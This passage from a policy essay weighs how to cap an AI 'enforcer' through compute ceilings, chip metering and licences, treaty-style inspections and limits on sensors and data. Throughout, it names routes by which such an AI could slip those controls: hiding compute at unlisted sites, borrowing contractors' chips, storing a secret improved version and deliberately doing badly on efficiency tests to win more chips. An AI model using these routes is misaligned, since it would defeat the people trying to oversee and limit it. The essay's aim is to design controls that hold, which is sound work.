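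These figures are very uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI was 7 million digital workers, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million. An enforcer would also probably use a larger model or let each copy think for much longer, so it could run far fewer copies. The law should therefore set its ceiling in chips or operations rather than copies, because auditors might never agree on how much thinking counts as one copy.

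### Hardware that enforces a limit

Counting compute lets people detect that an enforcer has exceeded its ceiling. Several proposals would go further and build the limit into the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term (only engineering remains), requiring research and development (plausible but without a working prototype), and speculative.

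A register of chips needs the least new technology. It gives each chip an identity and records its location from the factory to its destruction, and inspectors visit data centres to check those records. Ansari rates inspections as currently deployable and registers as near-term. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, agree that inspecting data centres and tracking shipments face no technological hurdles. It also helps that fewer than two dozen factories in the world made advanced chips in 2023. However, inspections take a lot of labour and don't show what the chips do after the inspectors leave.

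A "fixed set" limits which chips can work together. Each chip carries a list of approved partners and exchanges data with them at full speed, but its links to all other chips are slow. One proposal Ansari describes would keep those outside links below one gigabyte per second. Ansari rates limits built into the chip as speculative, because nobody has made such a chip, and limits on a building's network as near-term. Keep the Future Human is more optimistic and says that current AI chips already have the hardware for a first version of controls like these. Much of the disagreement is about who might attack the controls. The H100 can check that its own software is genuine, but its designers wanted to protect cloud customers from one another and gave little protection against an owner who physically tampers with the chip.

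Distributed training makes limits on networking between chips less effective. Training a large model used to require thousands of chips that exchanged data constantly, but newer methods let groups of chips work separately and compare results occasionally. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections, and one project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its machines once every 38 minutes. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who include fixed sets in their own plan, warn that fixed sets may not remain useful for long. Nobody knows whether distributed training can keep up with the largest models.

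The objection is even stronger for an enforcer. Copies of a finished model need to exchange far less data than chips training a new one, so a fixed set would do little to limit how many copies the enforcer runs. It could still make training a stronger successor harder.

Metering counts the operations a chip performs and stops the chip when it reaches its allowance. The cheapest version uses counters that the H100 already has. Ansari considers this the weakest version against a determined cheat, because engineers built the counters for finding bugs and firmware can access them. Petrie's design instead spreads about 10,000 tiny security blocks across the chip, each of which has its own counter and controls some essential circuit. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use about half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that blocks so small leave enough room for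 defences against physical attack. The taxonomy puts metering at the research stage and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips have it.

### Licences and sealed processors

Under offline licensing, a chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid licence. To get one, the chip generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs a message containing that number and an allowance of operations. The allowance might cover one week's work, which is about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for a Rubin chip at 20 per cent utilisation. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and adds the allowance to a counter, which falls as the chip works. Because each licence must contain a new random number, nobody can reuse an old one. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops. In a version from the research organisation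 RAND, it instead drops to 1 per cent of its performance, so a fleet of 100,000 chips would have the computing power of 1,000.

Under licensing, an enforcer loses compute unless people renew its license, whereas under a plain ceiling people have to act to shrink an enforcer that has misbehaved. It is therefore very important who holds the signing key. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock after purchase, so licensing has a commercial precedent. On Ansari's scale, a version that could resist a government with physical access to the chips still requires research.

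Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put a guarantee processor beside the AI chip and seal both inside a protective enclosure. All instructions and data for the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can count operations without double-counting, check licences and produce signed records of what the chip did. It could also prove that the chip did not do something, by accounting for all of the chip's operations. If sensors detect someone cutting into the enclosure, the system erases its secret keys and may also permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

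Ansari also places FlexHEG in the research category. Its designers are confident that some version would work, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and think strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has published how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip. A saboteur who could set off the tamper response across a data centre would disable the enforcer along with its chips. Barnett and colleagues give all hardware-enabled controls of this kind their lowest grade, which is for technology without even functional prototypes.

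The strength these controls need depends on the attacker. A company that wants to avoid a fee will mostly look for software flaws. A well-funded criminal group might recover a secret key from small changes in a chip's power consumption. A government laboratory could rewire a chip with an ion beam, but it could not do this to thousands of chips, so Ansari would worry more about a back door added at the factory. The taxonomy therefore recommends tamper-evident hardware, which shows traces of an attack, rather than unbreakable hardware.

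This scheme is poorly suited to an enforcer. An enforcer might find a logical flaw it could exploit on every chip at once, and if its own robots maintained the data centre, it would have physical access as well. Evidence of tampering also helps only if the people who find it can still act on it. A government caught breaking its seals has to fear other governments, but an enforcer strong enough to stop them all might not. To rely on tamper evidence, people would have to do the maintenance themselves and keep some way of switching the enforcer off.

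### Verification in the Scher agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed account of how officials could verify limits on compute. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²². Developers could give models that existed before the agreement up to 10²³ FLOP of further training. They would have to count the operations they performed or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that nobody could lower the count by changing the number format.

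Governments first have to find the chips. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, they would have 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into facilities declared to an international technical body. Chips belong to one cluster if they share a site, have links faster than 25 gigabits per second or work together over a network. Officials would search for the chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues expect that a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and that one with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000 and think fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

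After that, governments update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction, which stops anyone from writing off good chips as scrap. Monitors also follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility.

The limit of 16 chips makes illegal training slow. Sixteen H100s at half their peak 8-bit speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. They would reach the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴, so a small run would be much easier to hide than a prohibited one. The distributed methods that weaken fixed sets could also weaken this limit, since many small clusters could share one job. The draft therefore restricts research on training outside monitored sites.

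For a training run between the two thresholds, the developer submits all the code and data, with an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, after checking that it uses only permitted methods. During training, the technical body can ask for saved copies of the model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

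Inspectors also have to make sure that the other chips in declared facilities aren't being used for secret training. They can use cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. They can also ask operators to declare each job, then rerun some of those jobs to check that the results match. Slow cables between the chips would obstruct training with 2025 methods but still allow ordinary use of a model. If none of this gives enough assurance, the operator has to turn the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

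All this would be too slow to stop a large enforcer from training a new model. The fleet of 100,000 Rubin chips, at 20 per cent utilisation, would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 48 minutes. Its electricity use might not change much, because it would already have been running at that rate. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from power and network data with 95 per cent accuracy, but only when the operator isn't trying to fool it. If a founding law also banned the enforcer from training a successor, enforcing that ban would require continuous monitoring inside the data centre.

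### Inspecting the inspector

A limit on one enforcer's total compute is much easier to check. Everyone would know where its data centres were, so nobody would have to search a country for them. The founders could design the buildings for inspection, with one type of chip, sealed racks and a single power line. Scher and colleagues mention similar arrangements in the nuclear industry. American nuclear power plants each have two resident inspectors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to watch nuclear material around the world.

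Inspectors checking the total also don't have to understand what the enforcer is using its compute for. This helps because Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to tell whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work, and nearly all of an enforcer's computing would come from running an existing AI. People could enforce a simple ceiling at a known site with existing methods, by counting the chips and reading the power meter. They would want metering and licences mainly to control the enforcer between visits.

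But the enforcer could also use computers elsewhere, much like using the proxy agents Omohundro warned about. The world total is more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's Sales Explorer, while the 100,000-chip fleet is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s on the 8-bit measure.

A hidden 1 per cent of the world's compute would therefore add about 17 per cent to the enforcer's own. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, so 1 per cent of the world's compute would be a larger amount each year.

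The ceiling is hard to enforce because the enforcer has to monitor everyone else's chips to find rival superintelligences. If it also keeps the world register, it can leave out a data centre that secretly works for it. It could also borrow compute openly, since one way to check a company's declared job is to run it again, perhaps on the company's own machines. The founding law would have to count borrowed chips towards the ceiling, and someone other than the enforcer would have to look for them.

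Scher and colleagues' plan has no AI enforcer, but it faces a similar problem because neither the United States nor China would trust the other's inspectors. The plan therefore puts inspectors from both countries on site, each able to refuse approval. Both governments also keep their own intelligence services and can veto the technical body's decisions. This suggests that national inspectors should count an AI enforcer's chips themselves and own the meters on its power lines. Chip makers should send their production records to governments without passing them through the enforcer.

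Some existing evidence about compute doesn't depend on the enforcer's honesty. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates chip numbers from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' work, and Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* describes tracking data centres with satellite images and building permits. Estimates like these are too rough to reveal a few thousand missing chips.

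Governments could also revisit some of the data centres that the enforcer has approved. Suppose it has approved 1,000 and secretly uses ten of them. Inspectors who choose 50 at random have about a 40 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the ten, and with 200 visits the chance is about 89 per cent. They would still have to recognise the hidden work. Random visits can't find a data centre missing from the list of approved sites, so inspectors would also have to compare the number of chips the factories made with the number they can locate.

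Paired inspectors protect each country against cheating by the other, but not against the two agreeing to cheat together. If the United States and China both wanted the enforcer to exceed its ceiling, neither would report it. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, those two governments initially form the whole council that approves surprise inspections, so other countries could not force one. An enforcer's founding law could give countries outside the council their own inspectors and the right to send them in without the council's permission.

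## Does a fixed amount of compute keep an enforcer's power fixed?

A fixed ceiling on compute doesn't fix an enforcer's capabilities or its power relative to others. Even if inspectors count its chips every month and always find exactly 100,000, the enforcer can become far more capable as better software gets more out of each chip. It can also fall behind everyone else as they buy more chips.

### More from the same chips

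Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since a reference date. If efficiency doubles every *h* months, then after *t* months a fixed stock *C* is worth

*C* × 2^(*t*/*h*).

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 180 (2^(60/8)) over five years, so 100,000 chips could then train models that would have needed 18 million chips at the start.

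Newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Doubling time | Growth of a fixed stock in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 32-fold |
| 2.8-fold (the 2024 estimate) | 8 months | 180-fold |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 100,000-fold |
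| 50-fold | 2.1 months | 310 million-fold |

In Epoch AI's simplified picture, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about the same amount of capability. A 100,000-fold gain would therefore add five such steps, rather than make the enforcer 100,000 times as capable. That is still a large increase for an institution whose founders thought they had fixed its size.

The interval is so wide partly because the data are poor. A common method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and measure how fast that minimum falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* applied this method to a published index of model ability and found that the minimum fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Each trend line rests on only a few models, so one odd pair can distort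 it. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If that monthly rate held for a year, compute requirements would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

Other studies fit a statistical model to compute, capability and release date. They usually assume, wrongly, that every company has equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a critic of one such study, argued that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) examines both how much less compute a given capability needs each year and how much more capability a given amount of compute provides. The second measure is closer to the position of an enforcer with fixed compute. Epoch AI lists that work's main estimate as sixfold a year, and its direct comparisons between models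 as about tenfold, with individual cases from twofold to 400-fold.

### Would the gains continue under a ceiling?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that multiplying compute by efficiency assumes a software improvement helps equally at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some of the largest improvements help more in larger training runs. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Most of the measured progress came from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which matter more in larger runs. Much of the yearly gain in efficiency may therefore have come from companies increasing their training budgets about fourfold a year.

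Some experiments suggest that a ceiling on compute would also slow the growth of software efficiency, but they stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and their conclusions rely on a very long extrapolation to 10²³. The example fleet of 100,000 Rubin chips could also perform about 10²⁸ FLOP a year, which leaves plenty of room for large experiments. A University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the biggest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. An enforcer could get around that by reading about advances that others had already found.

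Better training data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms. Epoch AI notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs, yet a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would make the newer one a million times as efficient. A ceiling on the enforcer's data could therefore also slow the growth of its effective compute. The ceiling would be less effective if the enforcer trained on synthetic data, which it can produce on its own chips.

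The doubling time could also change if the enforcer used its copies for AI research. Better software would give it more research capacity, which it could use to improve the software again. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled this loop with the number of chips and human researchers held fixed. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI becomes able to do more kinds of research and also does more research per chip, with both improving fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

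Research per chip grows at an accelerating rate if efficiency doubles more than once each time the total research done so far doubles. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 doublings, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and progress accelerated in 49 per cent of the simulations. In the rest, assuming a constant doubling time would overstate how fast the enforcer grows. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which a capped enforcer would have to take from the same chips.

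### Training, longer reasoning and more copies

Most of these estimates are for training, but an enforcer would use most of its compute to run models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the software efficiency of running models improves about threefold a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition between companies. At that rate, a fleet that runs 210 million copies at human speed could run 630 million after a year, or keep the same number and let each one think three times as long.

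A ceiling on training alone would therefore leave much of the enforcer's power unlimited. At 20 per cent utilisation, the fleet could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 3.3 days, using less than 1 per cent of its yearly compute. It could use the rest for reasoning or for running more copies.

Longer reasoning can partly replace training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that newer methods improve a trained model's abilities by using more compute when it runs. Epoch AI lists early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as gaining about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would from ten times the training compute.

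The value of extra copies depends on how well they can divide the work. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers could be held back by the difficulty of splitting up their work and recombining the results. Copies can easily divide the job of watching 10,000 laboratories, but not the job of working out a single hidden adversary's plan, where a better model would help more than another million copies of the old one.

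*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* expresses the trade-off between numbers and quality as *N* = *KC*^γ, where *N* is the effective number of AI researchers, *K* is the compute available to run them, *C* is their capability, and γ sets how much capability counts. If enforcement works similarly, a ceiling on the compute used to run enforcers caps *K*, but *C* can still grow.

### Work on other people's chips

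An enforcer could also stay below its compute ceiling by hiring a contractor to analyse satellite images or by sending difficult questions to a commercial AI, because its own meters would record almost none of that work.

Research on compute has paid little attention to contractors, but the usual way of counting training compute has a similar gap. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the larger BERT model, and training it took only 3 per cent of the compute used to train BERT. Epoch AI explains that people normally count only the compute used to train the small model and leave out what was used to train the large one. A friendly company could therefore train a huge model on its own chips, and the enforcer could then copy most of that model's abilities with little compute.

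Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* would count far more, including every computation whose result could have changed a given AI output. Applied strictly to an enforcer, this rule would count the whole training run of every model the enforcer consulted. If one of those runs took 10²⁷ FLOP, asking that model a single question would use up about 9 per cent of the fleet's yearly total. Reading a newspaper article that a journalist wrote with the same model would use up as much. A workable law would probably count only the computing that others do at the enforcer's request, and would require contractors to keep records of it.

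The enforcer might also be able to order people to work for it. For example, it could require every data centre to reserve 1 per cent of its chips for monitoring software, which would at first give it the use of another 150,000 H100-equivalents. If the world's stock grew fourfold a year, the same rule would provide 9.6 million after three years, about 11 times the enforcer's own fleet. The founders could allow this for checks on each data centre's own computing, but they would have to stop the enforcer from using the reserved chips for anything else.

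### A fixed fleet in a growing world

A capped enforcer would become relatively weaker as everyone else's compute grew. How fast would depend on the world's growth rate, which governments might also limit. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends a US-China agreement that delays superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, participating countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones that they all monitor, and they let chip and robot production grow no more than fourfold a year. By 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. Companies need permits to build more, and demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

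Part of the purpose is to keep one country from outgrowing another. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150 per cent a year while China's grows by 100 per cent. If they started equal, the American economy would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years. An enforcer with a fixed fleet would fall much further behind than China, because it would not grow at all.

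Suppose the enforcer starts with 5 per cent of the world's compute, or 750,000 H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than in the example fleet. If the world's stock grows fourfold a year, it is 64 times as large after three years, and the enforcer's share falls to 0.08 per cent. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI, assumes this growth rate, with compute doubling every six months. Recent growth has been somewhat slower. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, and at that rate the share would be 0.19 per cent after three years.

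Plan A limits production of compute, but an enforcer's share depends on the total stock. According to a supplement quoted in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the stock grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and between 1.3-fold and twofold a year from 2034 to 2040, or roughly 10,000-fold overall. An enforcer with a fixed amount of compute that made up 5 per cent of the stock in 2030 would have about 0.0005 per cent in 2040, even if every country kept to the agreement.

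Software progress reduces the number of chips a rival needs. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how this weakens limits on training. Regulators set a threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, because they think models trained with less compute are safe. As efficiency improves, smaller runs produce equally capable models, so regulators have to keep lowering the threshold and monitor ever smaller clusters. Barnett thinks regulating compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

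Better training methods could quickly increase what a fixed number of chips can do, as the 16-chip limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues illustrates. Sixteen H100s need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If training efficiency tripled every year, after three years the same chips could train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today in 27 days. With tenfold yearly gains, they would need about 17 hours. Barnett gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold a year for these gains and considers them almost impossible to reverse, since people can't unlearn a method.

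Finding a rival after it has been trained would be harder still. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring has to cover more compute over time, or a large amount from the start. An enforcer whose fleet can't grow would have to start with plenty of spare capacity.

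Better software would help the enforcer as well as its rivals. If the world had 64 times as many chips after three years and the enforcer's software were 27 times as efficient, the enforcer's effective compute per chip it watched would fall by a factor of about 2.4, which might be manageable. If its software never improved, the factor would be 64.

### Absolute, share and indexed ceilings

The founders could let the ceiling change over time. An absolute ceiling is a fixed quantity, a share ceiling is a fixed fraction of the world's compute, and an indexed ceiling follows a formula set in advance. If the ceiling is multiplied by *k* each year, software efficiency by *s*, and the world's compute by *w*, then the enforcer's effective compute is multiplied by *k* × *s* each year and its share of the world's compute by *k*/*w*.

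Keeping effective compute constant requires *k* = 1/*s*, while keeping the share constant requires *k* = *w*. Both are possible only if *w* × *s* = 1, which can't happen while the world's compute is growing and software is improving. With *w* = 4 and *s* = 3, the results after three years are:

| Ceiling | H100-equivalents | Share of world compute | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 750,000 | 5% | 1 |
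| Absolute | 750,000 | 0.08% | 27 times |
| Share, at 5 per cent | 48 million | 5% | 1,728 times |
| Indexed to double every year | 6 million | 0.6% | 216 times |
| Indexed to cancel software gains | 28,000 | 0.003% | 1 |

A share ceiling keeps the enforcer level with other users of AI, but not with people, whose abilities grow far more slowly. If people's safety depends on being able to overpower the enforcer, an increase of 1,728 times could easily make them unsafe. A share ceiling also requires an honest count of the world's chips. If the enforcer kept the register, it could exaggerate the total to raise its own limit. Governments that wanted a larger enforcer could get one by building more data centres.

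A ceiling lowered to cancel software gains protects people from an enforcer that outgrows them, but makes the enforcer almost irrelevant beside the rest of the world. It also relies on an estimate of how fast software efficiency improves, which is the least certain number here. If the ceiling were based on a threefold yearly gain and the true figure were tenfold, the enforcer's effective compute would grow 37-fold in three years. If the true figure were twofold, it would fall by 70 per cent. Inspectors could test the enforcer's software directly, but the enforcer could then get more chips by deliberately doing badly on the test.

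A limit that follows a schedule written in advance, such as one doubling a year, needs no measurement and gives the enforcer nothing to manipulate, but the schedule could turn out badly wrong. Plan A uses a different kind of moving limit, which Astral Codex Ten describes as a ceiling on capabilities that the United States and China raise together. Limiting capabilities directly avoids having to estimate what an AI can do with a given number of chips, but capabilities are harder to audit than chips.

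The conflict between these aims would be much smaller if the world's compute stopped growing. Forethought considers an alternative to Plan A that bans new chip factories and data centres and lets AI improve slowly through software. A ceiling on the enforcer's absolute compute would then also cap its share of the world's compute, and it would lose ground only to rivals with better software. Forethought leans towards starting this way because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. The same reasoning favours setting an enforcer's first ceiling low, provided it can still do its job.

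### Could the law freeze the software?

The founders could forbid the enforcer from improving its own software, which would be stricter than Goertzel's inhibition against rapid change. If the ban worked, an absolute ceiling on chips would come much closer to a ceiling on power. But the enforcer would fall behind faster. With the world's compute growing fourfold a year and everyone else's software improving threefold, everyone else's effective compute would grow 12-fold a year while the enforcer's stayed the same. The enforcer's share of effective compute would fall from 5 per cent to about 0.003 per cent in three years.

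Bans on AI research are also hard to verify. Barnett suggests keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly, which might work because few people can advance the most capable systems. The method becomes far less effective once AI can do the research, because an enforcer's researchers would be copies of itself and inspectors would be interviewing the system they were trying to check.

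Barnett also mentions verifying that chips run only approved models. Inspectors could do this by rerunning a random sample of the enforcer's recorded outputs on a copy of the approved software. If the enforcer secretly used 1 per cent of its compute for something else, and 1 per cent of the records were therefore false, a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include at least one false record. But the fleet is so large that even a ten-thousandth of its yearly compute is about 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for a training run at the limit in the treaty by Scher and colleagues. A sample of 1,000 would have only a 10 per cent chance of detecting that, and inspectors would need about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance. They would also need to know that the records covered every chip.

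Inspectors also can't prove that no improved version of the enforcer exists. Barnett puts the largest open models at about one terabyte, small enough to fit on an ordinary drive, and considers verifying deletion an unsolved problem. The enforcer could store an improved version and switch to it once inspectors could no longer interfere.

An enforcer could become more capable even if its software were perfectly frozen. It could write better instructions for its copies, build new tools for them, or keep notes on which searches had worked. An inspector would find it hard to tell these from ordinary case files, and forbidding them all would prevent the enforcer from learning from experience.

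A ban on research wouldn't stop the enforcer from using other people's discoveries either. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that the plan requires all the leading companies to publish their algorithms, and the participating governments then decide which are too dangerous to use. Forethought warns that this builds up a store of banned techniques, which anyone who broke the agreement could adopt almost at once. Growing hardware makes such a break more dangerous. Forethought quotes an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes a runaway improvement in AI about five times as fast. If an enforcer with a share ceiling and frozen software came to have 64 times the chips, its runaway improvement would be about 18 times as fast. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes a weaker link, in which quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, so the same growth in chips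 would make the improvement 8 times as fast.

The founders could instead have an outside body, rather than the enforcer, decide on upgrades. This body would test each new version and estimate how much more it could do with the same chips. If the increase was too large, the body would lower the chip ceiling before installing the new version. The enforcer could then keep up with better software without choosing its own rate of growth. Sampling the enforcer's outputs would still be necessary, and the outside body would need experts who could judge a new version without relying on the old version's advice.

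## Have limits on sensors and data held?

Better software lets an enforcer do more with the same chips, but the enforcer still can't read records it never receives. A ceiling on sensors and data would therefore usefully complement a ceiling on compute. The evidence on whether such a ceiling would last comes from human institutions. Governments have limited what treaty bodies, police agencies and statistical offices may observe or keep, and in most of these cases somebody later tried to loosen the limit. The six cases discussed here were chosen because each has a clear written limit and a known history, so they can suggest why limits last, but not how often they do.

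### Ways to write the limit

The simplest version is a closed list of sensors. A founding law might allow only satellites, power meters on data centres and air samplers near laboratories. A list is easy to apply, because an inspector who finds a microphone doesn't have to decide what it was for. But a list doesn't limit how good each sensor is, so the law would also need limits on resolution. For a camera, resolution is the smallest distance at which two objects still look separate. A car covers about 90 squares 30 centimetres wide, but less than one square 3 metres wide. An enforcer can therefore tell a car from a lorry at a resolution of 30 centimetres, but can barely tell that something is there at 3 metres.

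A quota limits how often the enforcer can look. If it can make 1,000 inspections a year and picks at random from 10,000 laboratories, each laboratory has about a 10 per cent chance of a visit that year. A quota also needs a rule against using every inspection on the same laboratory, because otherwise the enforcer could send inspectors to an unpopular one nearly three times a day.

A retention period limits how long the enforcer may keep what it collects. If it collects two million records a year and must delete each one after six months, it holds about a million at a time, however long it operates. This limit is less effective for an AI than for paper files, because a system trained on the records may retain much of their content after they are deleted. The law would also have to restrict what the enforcer trains on.

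Purpose limitation forbids using data collected for one purpose for another. An enforcer could hold the bank records it needs to find chip smugglers, but not search them for tax fraud. The records stay on its disks, so only the rule prevents that search. Lists, resolution limits and quotas are closer to a town giving its police no tanks, because they limit what the enforcer has.

### Structured transparency

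For some jobs, an enforcer might not need the underlying information. A dog trained to smell explosives can tell a guard that a bag is dangerous without revealing what else is in it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to explain "structured transparency", its term for systems that enforce chosen rules about who can learn what, when, and what they can do with it. An enforcer built on this principle would learn only whether a defined violation had occurred.

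Ordinary records make this difficult. Anyone who receives a copy can reuse it. Useful facts also come bundled with others, as when a driver's licence shows a doorman the holder's address as well as their age. An auditor who looks for misuse usually has to see the data too, so the auditor also needs oversight. Trask and colleagues argue that cryptography can largely solve the bundling and auditing problems, but they think nothing can fully solve the copying problem.

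Suppose the companies that sell synthetic DNA receive two million orders a year. They could screen these orders without sending them to the enforcer by using a method called secure multi-party computation. Software splits each order into three pieces that look random on their own and sends each piece to a computer run by a different government. The computers exchange messages to compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences, but none of them can read it. The enforcer receives only a yes or a no. If one harmless order in 10,000 resembles a dangerous one, the system will raise about 200 false alarms a year, and somebody will have to open those orders, while the rest stay closed.

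Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts. Input privacy prevents the computers from reading the orders, and output privacy prevents the enforcer from inferring the orders from the answers. Input verification confirms that the orders came from the companies, and output verification confirms that the computers ran the agreed test. Flow governance determines who can change the test.

With an enforcer, the most dangerous part is the power to change the test. Each yes-or-no answer can halve a list of suspects, so 33 well-chosen questions are enough to pick out one person among eight billion. An enforcer that could ask anything would eventually learn almost as much as one that held the files. The three governments should therefore have to approve every new question. New questions would be needed, because a test for known viruses doesn't cover a new one. Forethought expects that anyone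 who discovers a new way to cause a catastrophe would have to tell the nightwatchmen what to look for. It also points to structured transparency as a sketch of how to keep a nightwatchman to its remit.

This kind of privacy also takes computing power. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them, takes a lot of computation even for simple tasks, while secure multi-party computation needs less computation but much more communication. An enforcer close to its chip ceiling could argue that it needs unencrypted data to save chips. Protecting the data also doesn't make the search itself a good idea. Trask and colleagues call their tools morally agnostic, and an enforcer could search for dissidents even with perfect encryption.

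The tools might be as useful for watching the enforcer as for limiting it. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) emphasises that small organisations could use them to audit information they cannot access. A small country could then confirm that the enforcer had run only approved searches, without seeing anybody's DNA orders.

### The test-ban network

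The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and bans all nuclear explosions, contains the closest thing to a closed global list of sensors. Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the monitoring network consists of the facilities named in an annex, which are 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Different stations detect shocks in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and airborne radioactive particles and gases.

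The negotiators made some changes harder than others. According to the treaty text published by CTBTO (2023), the organisation that runs the network, adding a new kind of sensor requires a formal amendment, even for satellites, which the text mentions as a possibility. Changing the number of stations or moving one takes a lighter administrative procedure, plus the consent of the countries directly affected. If a station breaks down, the head of the organisation can arrange temporary cover for a year, renewable for another, with the approval of its executive council, but the number of working stations may not exceed the number on the treaty's list. An AI enforcer's founders could copy this almost as it stands. They should make it easy to replace a broken camera but very hard to add a new kind of sensor, such as a first microphone.

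The list has held, but there has been little pressure to extend it. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 293 certified stations at the end of 2025, with another eight installed and 13 on which work had not started. The organisation has little reason to ask for a higher maximum while it is still short of the current one, and its members did not increase its budget for 2026 and 2027. The treaty also isn't in force. It must be ratified by 44 named countries, and CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) reports that 35 have done so. Until the other nine ratify, the network runs provisionally and the organisation can't carry out on-site inspections.

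The treaty explicitly allows countries to rely on their own satellites and sensors, and to offer the organisation data from stations that aren't on the list. This gives countries less reason to push for a higher limit, but it also lets the organisation receive data from beyond the limit. The organisation also runs three movable detectors in Japan to study the normal background of radioactive xenon. These seem to be outside the list too, though they are used for research rather than policing. An enforcer's founding law would have to specify whether research equipment and donated data count towards the limit.

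The same sensors have become more informative too. In 2025 the organisation's technical working group approved a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, to produce the first list of possible events for human analysts to review. The data also has more uses than before. By the end of the year 22 countries had signed agreements to use it for tsunami warnings, and CTBTO (2026) mentions research on whale behaviour and the timing of monsoon rains. Few people would object to any of this, but it shows that a list fixing the number of sensors does not limit what people learn from them.

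The comparison is generous to an AI enforcer, which might own the sensors, interpret the data and act on its own conclusion. Under the treaty, the countries that host the stations own and operate them, every member can get the data, and the members decide whether somebody has cheated. Once the treaty is in force, sending inspectors will require votes from 30 of the 51 countries on the executive council.

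### Image limits under the Open Skies Treaty

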